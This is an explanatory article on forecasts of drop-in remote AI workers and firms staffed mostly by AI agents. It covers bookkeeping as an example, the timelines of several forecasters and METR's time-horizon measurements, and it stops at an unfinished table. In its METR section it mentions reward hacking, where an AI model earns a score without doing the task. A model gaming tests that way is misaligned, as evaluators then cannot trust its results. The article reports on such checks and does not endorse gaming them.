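# Drop-in remote AI workers and firms staffed mostly by AI agents: the forecasts and the evidence

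## What are a drop-in remote worker and a mostly-agent firm?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that an employer could place in an existing remote job without redesigning the work, and that would do the job as well as a competent employee. A mostly-agent firm is a company in which AI agents do more than half of the work that employees would otherwise do. Neither is a legal or statistical category. Both ideas come from a debate about what happens to office work as AI systems move from answering questions to carrying out assignments. Some forecasters expect both soon. Skeptics doubt that the systems are dependable enough or that companies will reorganize quickly enough. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms for different claims.

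### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. An agent told to collect overdue payments would open the ledger, pick out the late invoices, write to the customers and record their answers. A chatbot replies with text and waits for the next message, so it could draft a reminder, but somebody would still have to find the invoice, send the email and note the reply. Both products can use the same model. They differ in the software it can operate and how long the user leaves it to work alone.

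Researchers and companies define AI agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its rival Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process and its use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 commercial products. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into smaller ones, change things in the outside world as well as converse, and cope with loosely worded instructions. The test for pursuing a complex goal was whether the product could use outside software at least three times on its own, starting from a general instruction, which is a low threshold that many systems meet without being able to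 hold a job.

Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can do the harm itself. If a chatbot suggests a bad payment, a person can still reject it before any money is lost, but an agent can make the payment directly.

### What the new hire would do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an influential description of the drop-in remote worker in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the future of AI. He argued that the chatbots of the time seemed smart enough to do a fair share of many people's work but did rather little of it because, like new recruits, they didn't know the company, its documents or its people. "A smart new hire isn't that useful 5 minutes after arriving", he wrote, but the same person is very useful after a month.

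Aschenbrenner thought three additions would turn the chatbot into a colleague. The first was onboarding, in which the system would spend its first days reading the company's documents and old message threads, talking with the team and studying the internal software. The second was the ability to use a computer as a person does, including joining video calls, answering email and working in the same applications as everyone else. The third was the ability to work coherently on long tasks. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Aschenbrenner suggested treating each token as a word of internal monologue. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, a few hundred tokens amount to a few minutes of thought, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. Chatbots in 2024 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently.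 A drop-in worker would need to use hundreds of thousands or millions, because after its first weeks a manager would expect it to finish a large project on its own.

"Drop-in" is the most economically important part of the phrase because it means a company can use the AI worker without reorganizing. Aschenbrenner expected weaker systems to require "tons of schlep to change workflows", where "schlep" means tedious effort. A company would have to break up its processes, connect its databases and decide who checks what before it got any value. A drop-in worker would instead join the team, take over the previous employee's accounts and answer to the same boss. Aschenbrenner therefore thought the economic effect might arrive in a jump, because the stronger system could make this reorganization unnecessary while companies were still adapting to the weaker ones.

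Part of this picture is now ordinary. The index by Staufer and colleagues, which covers products available at the end of 2025, includes five agents that work mainly by operating a browser or a computer. But the largest group, 13 of the 30, is business platforms on which the customer typically builds a workflow and assigns agents to particular steps. These platforms are useful, but they require the redesign that a drop-in worker would make unnecessary. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that progress might stall at expert chatbots instead of reaching expert coworkers, and that regulation or social choice could slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law.

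### Four claims that people run together

The debate involves four separate claims: that an agent can do a task, that an agent can do a whole job, that a firm can run mostly on agents, and that such a firm is viable. A viable firm covers its full costs, including human oversight, errors and unsubsidized computing, and remains competitive. People often mistakenly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

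Bookkeeping, for example, involves many kinds of work, even when done from home. The United States had about 1.6 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2024, and their median pay in 2025 was $50,670, according to O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The entry lists 28 tasks. An agent might be perfectly able to match order forms with invoices and record the result, but the list also includes payroll, tax forms, budgets, purchase orders, inventory, telephone calls and depositing cash and checks. Someone who bookkeeps from home has usually passed the cash and checks to a colleague but still has the rest to do. Of the clerks surveyed, 81 percent said it was extremely important to be exact.

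A job also has parts that no list of tasks captures well. New clerks often learn by working alongside an experienced one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, and they have to guard against misuse of the organization's money. They must know when a discrepancy is small enough to fix and when to tell an accountant. Later work also builds on earlier entries, so if a clerk records a van repair in January as the purchase of a van, the accounts stay wrong until somebody notices. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that Santiago Nestares, co-founder of DualEntry, gave a similar warning after his firm tested AI models on 101 accounting workflows. He said that without controls, errors can quickly spread through a company's financial reports.

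Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, designed a test closer to the job itself. It used a year of a real business's finances to check whether models could close the books, which means reconciling and finalizing the accounts for each period. The models of 2025 failed, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. That result is old for this field and is weak evidence about current models. The test's design remains more useful, because a model could get most entries right and still produce books that no owner could rely on.

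Suppose an agent can do a bookkeeper's whole job, and keeps a building contractor's books for months to the owner's satisfaction. Agents still do only a small fraction of the contractor's work, because most of it is done by bricklayers, electricians and site managers. Construction companies like this one employ 8 percent of American bookkeeping clerks. A drop-in bookkeeper would change the occupation a great deal but leave most of the firms that employ bookkeepers much as they were.

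Suppose a bookkeeping practice has 200 small clients. Agents post the entries, reconcile the bank statements and answer routine questions, while three people check the results and handle the difficult calls. This is a mostly-agent firm if employees would otherwise have done most of what the agents do. It could still be a bad business. The three reviewers may spend so long checking that the practice saves nothing, or it may have to compensate clients for penalties on late tax filings. Its costs may look low only because an AI company is selling computing below cost to win customers. Or it may break even but lose its clients to a practice where human bookkeepers with good software do the same work for less.

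A company does not have to fulfil these claims in order. A founder could design the bookkeeping practice so that no agent holds a whole job. One agent would read receipts, another would match payments, a third would draft the monthly report, and people would do the rest. Agents could do well over half the work in such a firm even if nobody ever builds a drop-in bookkeeper. The work has to be organized around the agents, which a new company can do from its first day but an established one finds painful. Proof that agents cannot fill existing jobs would therefore be strong evidence against the drop-in worker but weaker evidence against the mostly-agent firm.

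### Substitution and assistance

An agent substitutes for a person when it does work the person would otherwise have done, and the person does not have to redo it. It assists when the person still does the job, but faster or better. A study of accountants who use generative AI, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, seems to show assistance. The accountants supported more clients, closed the books sooner and gave better service, as Murray (2025) reported for Stanford's business school.

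An AI agent can still leave much of a job to its user. Staufer and colleagues use a scale that ranks a system's autonomy by its user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and their index includes products from the collaborator level upward. A bookkeeper who plans and divides the month's work with an agent still has a job to do. One who only approves the finished accounts has nearly been replaced as a bookkeeper, though someone must still be paid to approve them.

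Assistance can shrink a workforce too. If each accountant serves more clients and the number of clients stays the same, the profession needs fewer accountants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6 percent over ten years because software has automated many of their tasks and fewer people can do the same amount of work. It expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advising. A falling headcount is therefore weak evidence that agents have taken over anyone's job, so one has to look at who does the remaining work.

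### How much work could an agent reach?

Agents without robot bodies are limited to work that can be done on a computer. Estimates of how much work that is usually start from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a study from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman used survey data on nearly 1,000 US occupations and excluded those with a feature that rules out working from home, such as daily outdoor work, operating vehicles or spending most of the day on one's feet. The remaining occupations accounted for 37 percent of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46 percent of wages. Among office and administrative support jobs, which include bookkeeping, the share of jobs was 65 percent.

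Dingel and Neiman called their figure an upper bound because they excluded only jobs that clearly could not be done from home. They counted nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, at a time when schools had to teach remotely. Counting teachers as unable to work from home would cut the total by about six percentage points.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later examined the question with agents in mind. It had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in the same government database as remote or not, and the model labeled 34 percent as remote. That total is close to the earlier one, but the remote tasks are scattered across occupations. Only about 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three. Epoch AI suggests that its result differs from the 2020 study's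 because the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for doing a job adequately from a distance.

The task-based count is the better guide here. It suggests that agents could do roughly a third of tasks but a much smaller share of whole occupations, so they could take over a great deal of work while fully replacing people in comparatively few occupations. Both figures describe what software could do in principle, not how well any agent does the work.

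Figures on how many people work from home don't measure how much work an agent could do, though they often appear in the same arguments. Americans worked about 26 percent of paid full days from home in June 2026, according to WFH Research (2026), a project that surveys working arrangements. About 11 percent of full-time employees worked entirely from home in May, according to FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives a higher figure, 35 percent of employed people on the days they worked in 2025, because it counts anyone who did some work at home. An agent could replace a bookkeeper who spends the day using accounting software in an office as easily as one who does the same work at home.

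An occupation's suitability for remote work is not fixed either. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 600 million job postings in five countries and compared the American ones with Dingel and Neiman's ratings. In occupations rated suitable for home working, an average of 16 percent of US postings in 2025 offered at least one remote day a week, but the share ranged from almost zero to 59 percent across occupations. It reached 38 percent in some occupations rated unsuitable. They conclude that remote work depends on technology and on how employers choose to design jobs and run their organizations. Employers who want to use agents could likewise move tasks between jobs until more jobs are wholly digital, but that would mean redesigning the work.

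### The case for such workers, and three replies

The argument for expecting drop-in workers rests mainly on two trends. Agents are completing longer tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, and the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If both trends continue, at some point an agent will be able to do a month of a bookkeeper's work for less than a month of a bookkeeper's pay. Using a simple economic model, Epoch AI estimated that multiplying the supply of remote labor by 100 to 1,000 would roughly double US output even if in-person work remained a serious bottleneck, and could raise it more than tenfold if the two kinds of work could easily replace each other. Many economists would dispute the assumption about substitution behind the higher estimate.

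Skeptics reply, first, that an agent that usually succeeds at a long task may still fail too often for anyone to stop checking it, and checking costs money. Their second reply is that agents lack context and tacit knowledge, the things people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot state. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on how much remote work AI can automate, raises this objection to tests built from self-contained tasks, since full instructions remove much of a task's difficulty.

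The third reply is that organizations change slowly even when the technology is ready, and remote work is a fair example. Email, video calls and shared documents were in common use by 2019, yet Hansen and colleagues found that only about 3.5 percent of US job postings that year offered a remote day. By the middle of 2026 the share was 9 to 10 percent, but it took a pandemic to start the change. Employers in the same industry, hiring for the same occupations, still differ widely in how much remote work they offer.

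## Who has forecast such workers, and for when?

Forecasters have differed by decades on when AI will be able to do remote jobs, even when answering the same question. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Each gave a median, the date by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years (about 2027). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13 years (about 2036), and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said 40 (about 2063). Erdil has since made his estimate more than twenty years earlier, while Kokotajlo moved his slightly later and then back to roughly where it started.

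### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected something like a drop-in remote worker by about the end of 2027. He argued that OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. More computing power and better algorithms could produce another jump of the same size in the next four years, bringing models to the level of an expert worker. Onboarding, computer use and the ability to work on long tasks would then turn such a model into a drop-in worker. He gave no probability for this forecast. The growth in computing is easy to measure, but the comparison with human ability levels is only an analogy, and a model could reach expert level on examinations without being able to do a job.

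A play-money prediction market, *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, lets traders bet on Aschenbrenner's claim. "Yes" wins if, by December 24, 2027, it is publicly known that somebody has created roughly what he described, even if only for internal use. Aschenbrenner decides the outcome if he gives a verdict, and otherwise the market's creator does. Traders put the chance at 54 percent in September 2024, but that figure is two years old and doesn't show what they think now.

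The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through the next few years. In the July 2027 entry, titled "The Cheap Remote Worker", OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its best model that costs a tenth as much and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and businesses almost stop hiring programmers.

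In the AI 2027 scenario, the remote worker is a by-product of automating AI research. *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion paper, starts with a superhuman coder, which does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher comes next and does the same for the whole research job. Each speeds up the development of the next, and general ability follows within months.

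Scott Alexander, a co-author, warned in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* against taking 2027 as the group's central prediction, though readers often did. He described the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, and noted that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. In an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo defended the story form as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He said that writing out the details sometimes makes an outcome look less plausible than its author expected, and sometimes more.

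*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published the same month, made the opposing case. Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with roughly a 30 percent chance of it within ten. He objected that short forecasts extrapolate from how clever models seem, when nobody knows how clever a model must be to do most remote jobs. He preferred to look at the money involved. Using Dingel and Neiman's share of wages, he calculated that American employers pay about $7.4 trillion a year for work that can be done from home. The worldwide figure, with an allowance for poorer countries, is about $20 trillion.

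Erdil then asked when AI revenue would reach that sum, using the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as a proxy. If Nvidia's revenue kept multiplying at its long-run rate, AI revenue would get there in seven or eight years. If Nvidia instead kept adding $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil thought centuries was too pessimistic, but he expected growth to slow as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

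The $20 trillion threshold is the doubtful step, because it assumes that AI suppliers would earn about as much for the work as people earn now. If competition pushed the price of AI labor far below wages, agents could do all remote work while bringing in much less. Erdil also made a separate argument based on computing power. He guessed that AI would at first need about as much computation as the human brains it replaced. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips together had roughly a two-thousandth of the computing power he ascribed to the world's brains. On his assumptions about prices and spending, the total computing power of chips would overtake that of brains within about 20 years.

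Erdil also doubted the mechanism behind *AI 2027*, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, the better software does better research, and progress compounds without many more chips. He thought research would soon run short of real-world data and of computing power for experiments. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months without much growth in computing power.

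In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week (Patel 2025). The work would include chasing receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He regarded the lack of this ability as the main obstacle to using AI as staff. He thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He also expected the yearly odds of a breakthrough to fall after 2030, because companies could not keep increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold each year.

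Kokotajlo replied beneath the essay that he and Patel hardly disagreed about when AI could do taxes. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028 and thought that was a roughly equivalent milestone. They disagreed more about when AI would learn on the job. Kokotajlo expected this by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he thought automated research would by then be making inventions arrive sooner. That gap depends on how much AI can speed up its own development, which Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about.

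Some forecasts are hard to interpret because the milestone is vague. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that capable agents felt about a decade away. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for useful agents but seemed less strange if Karpathy meant AI that could do everything a person can.

### Revisions during 2026

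The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts before shortening them. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. News articles treated the new dates as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually.

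Three months later, in April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier instead, putting Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. The group defines an automated coder as AI that a leading AI company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative were laying off all its human software engineers. The main evidence was the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment about how capable an automated coder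 must be, and it shortens the forecast as faster progress would.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He argued that models were already clever enough in a sense, since they could answer questions in quantum physics, but were held back by confusion, hallucination, weak agency and a poor grasp of their own situation, all of which seemed to be improving. His odds leave a 25 percent chance that the milestone will take until after 2045, although 25 percent by 2027 is already very high for an event of this size.

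By August the AI Futures Project had become uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of around May 2028.

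The starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, as something like a lower bound, while answers to an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4. The group also announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, so those forecasts do not cover what will happen if governments or companies slow down.

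On November 5, after months with access to Anthropic, METR researchers reported that the company was making AI progress an estimated two times as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on this investigation, wrote the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold its safety policy describes as dramatic acceleration.

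In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They call this "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their simple extrapolations had the superhuman researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median arrival date of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution. Two of the simpler methods use Anthropic's own figures on productivity and automation, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that self-reported productivity may be too optimistic.

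Patel (2026) changed his mind in the same week. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expected AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He cited METR's report and Anthropic's figure that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. His main argument was an analogy with mathematics, where AI had gone from failing school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question, in 88 hours. AI still rarely invents new areas of mathematics, but Patel argued that AI companies have little need for new theory. They need training methods that work, and he thought AI could find those by persistently trying many well-defined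 ideas.

This is good evidence about AI research but much weaker evidence about bookkeeping. Tadepalli (2026) made this objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, though he had earlier written a largely favorable explainer of METR's report. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that the resulting AI will quickly master other fields, because those fields need data that an AI company can't generate on its own computers. METR's report doesn't address that point. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic's speed came partly from having more computing power for experiments.

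In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November revisions but not their size. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent, and thought anyone surprised by METR should have changed their mind months earlier.

The November forecasts are not independent of one another. Lifland's group and Patel relied on the same investigation of one company, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay.

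Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation, about five years sooner than his 2025 essay implied. He put the chance of a large software-only singularity in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Patel remarked that they agreed on far more than he had expected. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

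### The same year, different milestones

These forecasts predict different milestones. For each forecast, the table shows whether reaching its milestone would mean that an employer could hire an AI bookkeeper.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or odds | Would it supply a bookkeeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Drop-in remote worker | By about the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 30% within 10 years, 50% within about 20 | Yes, and it would already be in use |
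| Patel, June 2025 | A small business's taxes, start to finish | 50% by 2028 | For one project |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person | 50% by 2032 | Probably |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Not necessarily |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Very likely |
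| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Not necessarily |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Yes |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Yes, and it would already be in use |

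Two people can therefore agree on 2028 and still disagree about much of what matters to an employer. In April 2026 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028, and Patel had given 2028 as his even-odds date for AI doing his taxes. Someone could accept both dates and still think most remote jobs were safe until the 2040s, if coding turned out to be unusually easy to automate. Erdil's date for remote work is late partly because he measures revenue, which comes only after customers have adopted the technology. Alexander's milestone requires only that AI be intelligent enough. People who think institutions set the pace would expect a long wait between Alexander's milestone and Erdil's.

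A definition that mentions layoffs doesn't necessarily predict them. The automated coder is defined by a choice between two extremes, losing the engineers or losing the AI. A company that would rather lose its engineers might still keep all of them, because engineers and AI together are better than either alone.

Forecasts for individual tasks likewise differ from forecasts for whole jobs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of the group's researchers estimates how likely AI is, by given dates, to complete particular tasks from his own job well enough that he would want to use the result. He gives one task a 50 percent chance by mid-2028, but adds that this does not mean he expects to lose the job by early 2029.

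### Forecasts that have already come due

No forecast date for a general remote worker has passed, so only intermediate predictions can be graded so far. Most of them come from *AI 2027*, and its authors have done most of the grading. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent.

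An average like that can hide large misses. The AI newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data-center construction. The speedup that AI gave to AI companies' own engineering, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting point. Revenue at the leading AI companies was 80 percent of the prediction in February and later overtook it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November the acceleration METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

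The accuracy of individual entries has also varied. Lifland and colleagues judged the early 2026 entry, on automated coding, to be very accurate. They called the mid-2026 entry more of a miss because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as the story predicted, although the story was close in putting Chinese models about six months behind. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they had chosen to track it. In the late 2026 entry, AI takes some jobs and unsettles the market for junior programmers. Judging that entry requires employment figures for the last quarter, which are not yet complete.

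The group's formal model has underestimated how fast AI would advance. The group takes METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave that less than a 4 percent chance. Also in August, Lifland wrote that he was glad to have overruled an earlier model's median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder in favor of his own guess of 2030. Three months later, he expected something more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027.

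When Cotra reviewed her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had expected somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue. She then predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but within months she wrote that she had underestimated progress.

Erdil expects revenue growth to slow but gives no deadline. The early evidence is against this, at least for the leading AI companies. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in August, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, though they too expected growth to slow, to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

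One forecast due this month describes something close to a drop-in worker. In 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, told Patel that reliable computer-use agents would exist by the end of 2026. A user could ask for a completed tax return, and the agent would search the user's email and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about borderline expenses and submit the form. Patel bet against it. He has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), released on November 24, he still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn. Filing one return is a much narrower task, and an agent might manage it without being able to hold down the job.

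## What does the doubling of task length show?

The time horizon, which METR has published since March 2025, is the main evidence behind many of the shorter forecasts. In every version of the measurement, it has doubled within a few months. This growth is not in serious doubt. It shows that AI agents can finish harder and harder software tasks that come with full instructions and that a computer can mark. A bookkeeper's job includes some work like that, but also a good deal that is different.

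### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people, as it explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

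By early 2026 the test had 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to work that takes a person about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis published in October, reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

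Next, METR connects the AI model to software tools and runs it six times on each task, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task.

METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

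The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When the chance of success is 50 percent, the odds are even and the left side is zero. The time horizon H is the task length that makes the right side zero too:

H = 2^(α/β)

Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes. The 50 percent horizon is then 2⁷, or 128 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 65 percent chance of completing a task half as long and a 35 percent chance of completing one twice as long. An 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

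A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can still have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. METR's curve would predict about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. Something other than length must therefore make many of these tasks easy or impossible for a given model.

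### The doubling times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, it reported a doubling time of 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months.

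Some of the apparent speedup came from the new tasks. The doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days on the old tasks. The revision lowered METR's estimates for older models, by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4, and raised them for newer models, by 55 percent for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks and estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The successive estimates of seven months, 131 days and 110 days don't establish a steady acceleration, because they come from different tasks and the first includes years that the second leaves out. The newest estimate also falls between METR's two January estimates for recent models, so by itself it is little evidence that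 the pace changed during 2026.

The table gives the horizons of some leading models at 50 percent success. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR's January revision.

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
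| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures for the newer models are probably a little high. METR (2026) explained in a March note that it had corrected a modeling mistake. The correction cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones.

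On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model in this series, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and a few more successes or failures can change the estimate greatly. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task.

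### Extending the trend to a month or a year of work

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and it will reach a target H after d × log₂(H/H₀) months. As an illustration, take a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. That was the most METR considered its tasks able to measure reliably, and is not the score of a particular model. A working month of 167 hours is about ten times as long, so it is 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings away.

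| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
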